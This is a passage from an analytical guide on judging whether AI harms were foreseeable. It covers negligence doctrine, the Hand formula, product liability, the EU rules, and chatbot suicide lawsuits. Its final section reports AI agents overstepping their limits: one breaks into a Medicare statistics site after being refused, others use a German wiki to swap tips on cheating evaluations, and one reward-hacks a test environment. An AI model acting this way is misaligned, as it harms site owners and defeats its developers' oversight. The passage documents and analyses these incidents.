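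Judges don't always define the type of harm that broadly. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a bath of molten chemicals. The cover didn't splash anybody, but a minute or two later it reacted with the liquid, which erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated a splash as foreseeable and the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the employer wasn't liable. A coder who describes a harm in just enough detail to choose a precaution would probably treat the two as the same kind of accident, because securing the cover would have prevented both. The rule for coders is closer to *Hughes* than to *Doughty*, and a code based on it can't predict every court's decision.

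Under *Hughes*, a bizarre technical cause is rarely a defence in itself for an AI developer. If medical transcription software invents a drug dose, the patient's lawyers have to show that a careful company would have expected errors in doses, not that anybody could have predicted which words would trigger the error.

Unforeseeable acts by other people can also limit liability. In litigation over social media's effects on schools, the Northern District of California's *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint* let most of the claims against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube proceed, but excluded harms caused by third parties' unforeseeable conduct. This defense is much weaker when the third party does what the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a company that sells a voice cloner without any safeguards would struggle to argue that its use for fraud was unforeseeable.

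### From the four categories to legal claims

The categories correspond only roughly to legal outcomes, even if the plaintiff can prove that the company caused the harm.

| Code | Ordinary negligence | Other possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Seldom needed, because the plaintiff can claim for an intentional wrong such as fraud | Punitive damages |
| Foreseen and accepted | Breach if a reasonable developer would have done more to prevent the harm | Recklessness and punitive damages |
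| Foreseeable but missed | Breach on the same condition; "we did not foresee it" is no defence | Occasionally recklessness |
| Surprise | Normally no breach | Liability without fault, where a statute or court imposes it |

Negligence requires that reasonable care would have prevented a missed harm or reduced the risk, not just revealed it. Suppose the maker of a translation app never considers that it might mistranslate allergy warnings. A careful company would have noticed the danger, but it might also have found that every practical alternative made more mistakes, and released the app with a clear warning. If the maker gave the same warning for some other reason, its failure to think about allergies made no difference to the risk.

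Actual knowledge matters more when the plaintiff alleges recklessness or asks for punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Under the *Restatement*, a defendant is reckless if it fails to take a precaution so easy that the failure shows indifference, and it either knows of the risk or knows facts that would make the risk obvious to others in its position. The second alternative covers more than the *Model Penal Code*'s "consciously disregards". A company that received a hundred complaints about invented doses and never drew the obvious conclusion could be reckless in a civil case, even if a coder decides the company missed the harm.

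California allows punitive damages for "malice", which includes despicable conduct with conscious disregard for other people's safety. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, and if the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been involved in the conduct or knowingly approved it. The codebook similarly requires that a warning reach someone with authority over the project, but a project manager who could delay a release might not be senior enough for punitive damages. Ordinary negligence law is less demanding than the codebook, because American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn if it matters to their jobs, even if they don't tell their managers.

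### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand turned the comparison of risks and precautions into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with nobody aboard. He reasoned that its owner was careless if keeping an attendant on the barge would have cost less than the expected loss:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. A reasonable person takes the precaution if B is less than the expected loss, P times L.

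The result depends heavily on how narrowly somebody describes the harm. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that stops its software from sending unauthorised payments. After an accident, the developer's lawyers calculate the probability of the exact sequence of errors that occurred. It was 0.01%, and the loss was $500 million:

0.0001 × $500 million = $50,000

On these figures, the safeguard costs 40 times as much as the loss it would be expected to prevent. But it would also have stopped many other sequences of errors with similar losses, and the probability that at least one would occur was 1%:

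0.01 × $500 million = $5 million

The developer should therefore have bought the safeguard. If the 1% consists of 100 different sequences, each with a probability of 0.01%, a developer who weighs the safeguard against each sequence separately will reject it every time, even though it is worth two and a half times its price.

A plaintiff can make the opposite mistake by counting events that the safeguard wouldn't have stopped. If the safeguard would prevent only 30% of the expected loss, its benefit is $1.5 million and it isn't worth buying. The break-even point is 40%. So P should cover all the events that the safeguard would prevent, and no others.

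The formula also shows why not knowing about a flaw is a poor excuse when testing for it is cheap. Suppose that, before release, the software has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, and that a flawed version has a 10% chance of causing the $500 million loss. A $100,000 test would reliably show whether the software has the flaw, and the $2 million safeguard would completely fix it.

| Choice | Expected cost |
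|---|---|
| Release without testing | 1% × $500 million = $5 million |
| Add the safeguard without testing | $2 million |
| Test, and add the safeguard only if needed | $100,000 + 10% × $2 million = $300,000 |

A developer that skips the test has no knowledge of the flaw, but its ignorance is itself the result of a careless decision.

Real cases seldom provide such numbers, and American judges rarely include the formula in jury instructions. Hand acknowledged two years later that attempts to quantify these factors were illusory, and useful mainly for showing which factor might decide the case. The formula is still a good check on an argument about foreseeability, because to apply it each side must name a precaution and say what it would have prevented.

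### Unpredictable systems and proposals for reform

Legal scholars disagree about whether these rules work for AI. Matthew Scherer argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that some systems are useful because they find solutions people wouldn't consider. His example was C-Path, a program that learned to predict breast cancer patients' survival from tissue images. It found that the tissue around the cancer cells was more useful for predicting survival than pathologists had thought. If a similar system learns something harmful after it leaves the developer's control, a court might decide that the developer couldn't have foreseen the harm, and the victim could go without compensation.

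The usual reply relies on *Hughes*. A cancer program that finds an unexpected pattern may still harm patients through wrong diagnoses, a harm its developer should expect. Scherer himself suggested that designers might intend a system to behave unexpectedly even if they don't intend a particular act. His concern is strongest when the type of harm is new. In early 2025, for example, few developers would have tested whether training a model on insecure code made it praise Hitler.

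Scherer proposed an expert agency that would certify AI systems as safe. People harmed by certified systems would generally have to prove negligence, while companies that sold uncertified systems would be strictly liable and would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. This would give developers a reason to show the agency their test results before release.

Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) is about people, such as doctors, who rely on AI when making decisions. A doctor may know that a diagnostic tool is wrong for 5% of patients but have no way to tell which ones. The general risk is foreseeable, but the doctor's only precaution in an individual case may be to ignore the tool, which could be more dangerous. Selbst also points out that people are bad at supervising automated systems and that errors may fall disproportionately on some groups. A court that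 examines only the doctor's last decision might find nobody negligent.

A court can avoid much of this problem by also examining earlier decisions. The hospital chose the tool and could have tested it on its own patients, and the developer could have reported where it performed badly. But a small clinic can't do much testing, and if the errors follow no pattern that testing can detect, the hospital has little more information to act on than the doctor does.

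Gabriel Weil would make fault matter less for the most dangerous systems. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he notes that plaintiffs in a negligence case have to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently. If nobody knows how to make an advanced system reliably safe, a developer could follow the best available practice, cause a disaster and owe nothing. Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying such systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite, so that developers pay for the harm even if they were careful. Developers would then have a reason to look for dangers that they could miss without being negligent.

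Weil also addresses disasters so large that they would bankrupt the developer or leave no court to hear the case. He would have courts award punitive damages, even without proof of malice, for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would then bear some of the cost of a catastrophe before it happened.

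One objection is that strict liability discourages useful products as well as dangerous ones, because a developer pays for the harm but doesn't receive all the benefits. Foreseeability would also still matter under Weil's proposal. Under the *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common usage and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model might qualify, but running an ordinary customer-service chatbot almost certainly wouldn't. Once an activity qualifies, though, the difference between a missed harm and a surprise matters much less.

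In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make the more modest proposal of judging the people and organisations that build and use AI software by objective standards, such as whether they reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Some legal claims depend on a state of mind that software doesn't have. For instance, an American politician who sues for defamation has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a bribery conviction, perhaps nobody at the company knew about the statement before the user read it.

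This would prevent companies from avoiding liability by delegating acts to software. But strict liability is the only standard Ayres and Balkin discuss that avoids the question of what a careful company would have done. The others don't require proof of what the company had in mind. A court must still decide which risks were foreseeable and how much the company should have spent on reducing them, and these judgments are the harder part for coders as well as courts.

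### Defective products and foreseeable misuse

People injured by AI can also claim that the product was defective. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on product liability recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is unsafe without it. The test for warnings is similar. Claims about AI mostly concern design and warnings, so foreseeability matters even though lawyers often call product liability "strict".

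States differ on how much foresight to require. Florida's supreme court rejected the 1998 design test in 2015 and kept one based on what ordinary consumers expect of a product. California also allows a consumer-expectations test for some products, and that test doesn't depend on what the manufacturer could have known. But California plaintiffs who bring a strict liability claim over a missing warning must show that the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A warning claim over a harm coded as a surprise could therefore fail, but a design claim might still succeed.

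The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Under the new directive, claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. In some cases courts must presume a defect, for instance if the product failed to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

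The new directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. To use it, the manufacturer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when the product went on the market, or while it was still under the manufacturer's control. A software company that supplies updates may keep control for years. Countries can exclude the defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 directive.

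A code of "surprise" isn't enough to establish this defence. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the European Court of Justice held that the defence under the 1985 directive depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what companies in the industry usually knew or did. Suppose a university laboratory had published a test that would have revealed a flaw in a translation app, but no reasonable company of the manufacturer's size would have found or used it. A coder could record the harm as a surprise because reasonable care would not have revealed it, but the manufacturer could still lose the defence because the knowledge existed and was accessible.

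The EU AI Act regulates developers directly and uses foreseeability to define what they must check. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also assess risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse is still foreseeable when a provider's terms of service forbid it but people predictably ignore the prohibition. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the start of the high-risk rules.

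The Act's ban on manipulation is wider still, covering certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Regulators can therefore act without proving that the developer aimed to distort anyone's behaviour, though a coder would need to show that aim before recording the harm as intended.

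### The chatbot lawsuits

American courts have begun to apply these rules to chatbots, but they have mostly ruled on whether claims can proceed. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been using Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide in 2024. She sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google, claiming among other things that the companies knew their technology was dangerous and released it to children anyway.

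Character.AI denied that it owed any legal duty. In its motion, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), it argued that the lawsuit sought to restrict protected speech and that product liability law didn't apply to a service or to intangible ideas. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She found no custody or similar relationship that would create a duty to prevent suicide. But the complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew of the risks, and they could owe a duty under Florida law because they had released a product that created a foreseeable danger they could control.

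Conway also let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. This helps plaintiffs show foreseeability, because a company can predict that children will use an app that doesn't check their age even if nobody could predict a particular conversation.

The claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI required actual knowledge, so negligent or reckless ignorance would not be enough. Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had described defects in an earlier model called LaMDA and that several employees had researched the dangers to users. Conway held that these allegations described more than Google ignoring red flags and, if true, could support an inference that Google knew. But at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a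 coder can't treat the ruling as evidence that Google knew.

The case never reached a decision on those facts. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle it, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies had also agreed in principle to settle several similar lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). A settlement doesn't show that a harm was foreseeable, because companies also settle to avoid expense, publicity or the release of internal documents. The legal commentator Eric Goldman had warned that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases would end (Goldman, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

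In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI could automatically block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If they prove this, they will have shown that a precaution was available and already in use for another purpose. They would still have to show that it would have worked without, for example, cutting off people who were asking for help.

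OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years. In its court filing, OpenAI also attributes the harm to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted by TechSpot) and says that he broke terms of service forbidding users to ask for advice about self-harm.

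These defences partly conflict. OpenAI banned requests for advice about self-harm and trained ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to help, so it had almost certainly imagined such conversations, and it is difficult to call this type of use unforeseeable. OpenAI could still argue that it had not foreseen its safeguards failing in this way. A coder should therefore look for tests or complaints from before Raine's death that showed the safeguards failing in similar conversations. The defence about causation is separate, because even a foreseeable danger creates no liability if it didn't contribute to the death.

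Raine's case is now part of a coordinated group of lawsuits in San Francisco, where Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a lawyers' overview from January 2026, found that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in *Raine*, and that courts had not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI. No court appears to have since decided, on full evidence, whether a chatbot's maker should have foreseen a user's suicide.

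Other cases concern harm to third parties. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that OpenAI had both actual knowledge and constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known. *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports her claim that OpenAI "knew this would happen". Her complaint also says that ChatGPT, and by extension OpenAI, "should have realized" what the suspect's messages would lead to, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Lawyers often make both allegations so that they can still win if they prove only the weaker one, but a coder has to treat them separately.

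In response to a lawsuit over the FSU shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI may be right that it could not have known this gunman's plans, but that does not settle whether it should have expected some users to plan violence. A stalking victim in California alleges more specifically that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). If a safety employee had reviewed the stalker's messages or a complaint about him, OpenAI would have had a warning about him in particular as well as about a general type of risk.

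One incident can also involve two types of harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state lawsuit focuses on her death and a federal one on his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case proceeded, a procedural ruling that did not address fault (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The two deaths should have separate records, because warnings that a chatbot might encourage suicide don't necessarily show that it might encourage a user to kill someone else.

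The states' lawsuits could produce conflicting answers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and the eight other states followed in October, so Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider many of the same claims in parallel. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The complaints also cite whistleblowers and internal critics as evidence that the company should have known about the dangers. Proof that OpenAI misled parents about safety might support liability for deception without showing that OpenAI should have foreseen a particular death.

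### Using incident codes in court

An incident database is most useful in court as evidence of notice, meaning a company knew or should have known about a type of harm. Suppose the patient injured by the transcription software sues over its June 2025 release. Her lawyer finds 14 incident records of similar software inventing text. Journalists had published reports on nine of them by then, including three about medical use. The other five are too late to show notice before the release.

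The nine records are good evidence that careful developers could have learned of the problem. American courts often hold manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that asbestos manufacturers had to keep up with scientific discoveries about the dangers. A court could likewise expect a maker of medical software to follow well-publicised failures of similar products. It would want to know how similar they were, so three reports about doctors' notes would probably be stronger evidence than six about television subtitles.

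News reports can also prove notice more easily than they can prove that the events they describe happened. Under the American hearsay rule, a lawyer generally can't use a newspaper article to prove that software invented a dose at another hospital. The same article may be admissible to show that a public warning existed, because the warning could have prompted a careful company to run tests even if some details were wrong. The AI Incident Database records alleged harms, so it is better suited to proving notice than to proving that the harms occurred.

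The category a coder assigned is weaker evidence than the reports behind it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that none covers every incident. The opposing lawyer could cite a different taxonomy. A company also couldn't rely on an "unintentional" code from Hoffmann's scheme to show that it meant no harm, because the scheme assigns that code by default to borderline cases without evidence of intent.

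A code also can't settle what a reasonable developer would have done. Nine reports don't give the probability in the Hand formula unless somebody knows how often people used the software, and they don't show what a better design would have cost. The parties would need evidence on those points, usually from expert witnesses. The jury might also hear what other developers did, but common practice isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. He reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires.

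A judge might exclude a code of "foreseeable but missed" because it comes close to telling jurors how to decide the case and the coder may have had the same hindsight bias as they do. Courts also restrict some evidence that coders can use. For example, a coder assessing whether a developer would have changed its objective can consider the developer's later safety improvements. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents plaintiffs from using such improvements to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

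The patient's lawyer would do better to present the dated reports and ask the company who had read them. If the database's records appear in a risk assessment that the release manager signed in May 2025, they are evidence of what the company actually knew.

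## Testing a claim that a harm was unforeseeable

After an AI accident, a company may announce that nobody could have predicted it, often within days and long before a lawsuit or an inquiry releases any internal documents. The company can also easily make the claim true by describing the harm in enough detail. Anyone checking the claim needs a fixed procedure, and should expect to revise the answer as evidence comes out.

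### A five-step test

1. Copy the speaker's exact words, then restate the harm in only as much detail as someone would have needed to choose a precaution.
2. Identify the speaker, the decision that the speaker is defending, and the date of that decision.
3. Look for earlier instances of the harm, and for warnings that had reached the speaker by that date.
4. Ask whether an ordinary precaution against a broader class of harms would have prevented this one.
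5. Grade the claim.

Companies often claim less than their critics think, so the exact wording matters. A company that calls a harm "unintended" may still have foreseen it, and "unprecedented" means only that the harm had not happened before. Many unprecedented events are foreseeable. For example, engineers can calculate whether a new bridge will hold even though that bridge has never collapsed.

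The test also depends on whom the claim covers. A single earlier prediction refutes a company's claim that nobody could have predicted a harm. If the company claims only that its own staff could not have predicted it, the researcher has to find out what the staff knew and what a careful company in their position would have discovered. Internal messages and test results are again the best evidence for this.

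The fourth step identifies claims that are true but excuse very little. Suppose a bank's chatbot reveals other people's balances when a customer writes to it in Morse code. Perhaps nobody at the bank had thought of Morse code, but giving the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's account would have stopped this trick and many others that nobody had thought of.

| Grade | What the evidence shows |
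|---|---|
| Contradicted | The speaker had seen the same harm before, or had received a specific warning of it |
| Weak | The speaker could have found a close precedent or warning, or an ordinary precaution would have prevented the harm |
| Undecided | The records are missing or conflict |
| Supported | A thorough search finds no close precedent or warning, and no ordinary precaution would have worked |

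### Microsoft's Tay chatbot

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote like a teenage girl and learned from the people who talked to it. Within a day it was praising Hitler and insulting women and minorities, and Microsoft took it offline.

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice president in Microsoft's research division, explained what had happened in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay under many conditions, but that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He said Microsoft had made "a critical oversight" and took responsibility for not seeing the possibility in advance. He added that nobody can fully predict how people will misuse such a system without learning from mistakes.

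In most of this statement, Microsoft admits that it missed something, though critics often remember it as a claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Only the remark about predicting misuse makes that claim, and it is so broad that it would cover any public chatbot. A more useful description of the harm is that *users work together to make a public chatbot post racist abuse, and its filters don't stop them*. The relevant decision is Microsoft's launch of Tay on Twitter with those filters.

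A close precedent occurred in February 2015, when the website Gawker tricked an automated Coca-Cola campaign on Twitter into posting lines from *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola suspended the campaign. Hobbyists who made Twitter bots also knew about the problem. One of them, the programmer Darius Kazemi, had released a free slur filter in 2013.

Microsoft knew that Tay's users might behave differently from users of XiaoIce, the similar chatbot it already ran in China, because Lee described the move to a "radically different cultural environment" as part of the experiment. This weakens any argument that Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce, which Lee said about 40 million people were using, gave it reason to think the harm was unlikely.

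Ordinary precautions would probably have limited the damage. Tay wrote some of its worst posts when users told it to "repeat after me", and Microsoft could have removed that function. It could also have paid testers to provoke Tay, or released Tay to a small group before opening it to everyone on Twitter. A filter for slurs would have been less effective, because someone can deny the Holocaust without using a slur.

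The claim that nobody could have predicted this harm is therefore weak, and the launch fits "foreseeable but missed". The evidence that Microsoft didn't foresee it comes mainly from Microsoft, so a coder should mark actual foresight as "potential" rather than "known". Lee never identified the vulnerability, and it is unclear whether anyone on the team had raised the Coca-Cola case or asked for a smaller launch.

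### Excuses and genuine surprises

Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns about technology. The phrase makes a harm sound like bad luck, when it may have resulted from a design team's choices about whom to consult, what to test and when to stop looking. For example, if a team building a video doorbell never speaks to anyone who has left a violent partner, it may not realise that people will use the doorbell to monitor their partners. The team can honestly say that it didn't anticipate this use, even though its choice not to ask helps explain why.

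People who argue that some harms are real surprises often cite *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow studied systems that are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, a light led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. Each problem was manageable alone, but together they caused part of the reactor core to melt.

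The number of possible combinations supports Perrow's argument. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of parts and 161,700 possible groups of three. A company could test every part and every pair and still miss the combination that causes an accident. The problem is worse for AI agents because they can use websites and software that their developers have never seen.

But Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the structure of such systems makes them inevitable. A company that knows it runs a system of this kind should expect an accident, even if it can't predict which one. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because their accidents would be too terrible. So the theory can support a company's claim that the sequence of events surprised it, but it undermines a claim that the company was surprised anything went wrong.

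AI developers have also pointed to abilities that appear without warning. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model's overall performance improves smoothly with size, while particular skills can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. A developer who had tested only the small versions might reasonably have expected the largest to be bad at arithmetic.

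In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that some of this suddenness depends on how people measure a skill. Many of the jumps disappear when a test gives credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%, which looks like a leap to someone who counts only finished tasks.

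The leap can still be harmful, because a break-in does damage only once it is complete, but a developer can often see it coming. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave smaller models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger ones would master it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. In 2022, a developer could fairly argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the ability behind it appeared abruptly. By 2026, a developer making that argument would have to explain why it hadn't measured the steps.

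The two sides mainly disagree about whether looking harder would have helped. Parvin and Pollock's argument is most convincing when the developer could have learned about the harm by asking the people affected, and Perrow's when several faults had to coincide to cause the harm and the developer had already looked for problems.

### How much a warning is worth

When a company says a harm was a surprise, critics often point to an old warning. They can nearly always find one, because Slattery and colleagues' repository lists 1,725 risks, and a list that long will contain something resembling almost any harm.

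Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little this proves:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the harm was foreseeable ÷ probability of the evidence if it was a surprise)

Suppose a coder initially thinks there is a 50% chance that reasonable care would have revealed a harm, so the odds are 1 to 1. The table uses invented probabilities to show how three kinds of evidence would change those odds.

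| Evidence found | If foreseeable | If a surprise | Ratio | New probability that it was foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is on a general list of risks | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |
| The press had reported it in a rival's similar product | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| An employee had warned of it specifically | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |

Finding a harm on a general list barely changes the probability that it was foreseeable, because the list would probably include it either way. The harm's absence from the list is better evidence. On these figures, the list omits 5% of foreseeable harms and 15% of surprises, so if the coder can't find the harm there, the probability that it was foreseeable falls to 25%.

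Finding an internal warning, by contrast, is nearly decisive evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Failing to find one lowers the probability that it was foreseeable only to about 41%, because most foreseeable harms in this example produce no such warning. A company that says it searched its files and found no warning therefore gives only a little support to its claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

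Coders should also avoid counting the same warning more than once. Ten independent lists, each with the same small effect, would raise the probability from 50% to about 75%. But people who write risk lists copy from each other, as the identical risk sections on Hugging Face show, so ten lists may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

A warning deserves weight if it was:

- *specific* enough to suggest what to check or change;
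- *probable*, meaning that whoever gave it had a reason to think the harm might really happen;
- *received* by somebody at the company who could act on it;
- *actionable*, meaning that the company could have done something about it at a tolerable cost.

A warning from before the Three Mile Island accident passed all of these tests for the company that built the reactor, but not for the company that ran it. In September 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators also cut back the cooling water. The reactor escaped damage because it was running at low power. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to give operators clearer instructions. The presidential commission on the later accident found that the company never sent them out. Babcock & Wilcox therefore had a specific warning, based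 on a real event, with a cheap remedy, but the operators at Three Mile Island had never received it.

Even a specific warning may have been one of many. If a developer's staff give 500 warnings in a year and only 5 come true, a manager who reads one has little reason to think it will be among the 5. Coders should ask how many other warnings the manager had received, and whether anything, such as an earlier near miss, made this one stand out.

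### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines. When the agent couldn't get the information by ordinary means, it tried other techniques and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI later told the Australian government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

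Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, citing documents tabled in parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

OpenAI never quite claimed that the breach was unforeseeable. Its statement *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and describes "a new kind of cyber incident". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the breach was accidental and "not super-sophisticated". Kwon did mention "the novelty of this situation", but he was explaining what OpenAI had learned about notifying people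 late, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026). A researcher should therefore test the claim about the breach separately from the claim about the late notification.

For the breach, the relevant decision is OpenAI's choice to keep giving research agents live internet access with the safeguards it had in June. The harm is that *an agent doing ordinary research breaks into a website that refuses its requests, and neither network restrictions nor monitoring stops it*.

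OpenAI's own researchers had described a similar danger almost five years earlier. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues presented a model that answered questions by searching the web. They pointed out that a model able to fill in online forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its answer, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model discovered it. They thought the risk was very low for their model, which could only run searches and follow links, but expected it to grow as models improved.

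The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a case closer to a break-in. When a fault stopped a security exercise from starting properly, the model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. This happened inside OpenAI's own test environment, and the model was supposed to be hacking something, whereas the Medicare agent had an ordinary research task. Still, developers had seen many cases of reward hacking by then, so they knew that an agent might find an unauthorised route to its goal.

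**Earlier instances.** OpenAI's agents had probably done similar things before June. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the research group Transluce found "strong evidence" that the agents may have been trying to hack websites since March, and weaker evidence from November 2025. The agents were working on ordinary data tasks. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that dates two unsuccessful attempts, on a university library and a public data site, to late May.

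These attempts count as warnings to OpenAI only if somebody there had noticed them, and often nobody had. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, the earliest from January. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a neglected German programming wiki for about two months in 2026 to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations. They made more than 15,000 edits and were still active in June, when the moderators began deleting their pages. Independent researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI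 has not said when it learned of this. If it learned before 18 June, it knew that its agents were misusing live internet access before one of them broke into the Medicare site, which could change whether the break-in counts as unforeseeable.

**Precautions.** OpenAI now gives agents in these research environments stored copies of web pages instead of live access. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the breach and alerted staff (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Improvements made after an accident don't prove that a careful company would have made them earlier, but the idea of keeping agents off live websites wasn't new. *WebArena* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test for web agents, has them work on imitation websites run by researchers.

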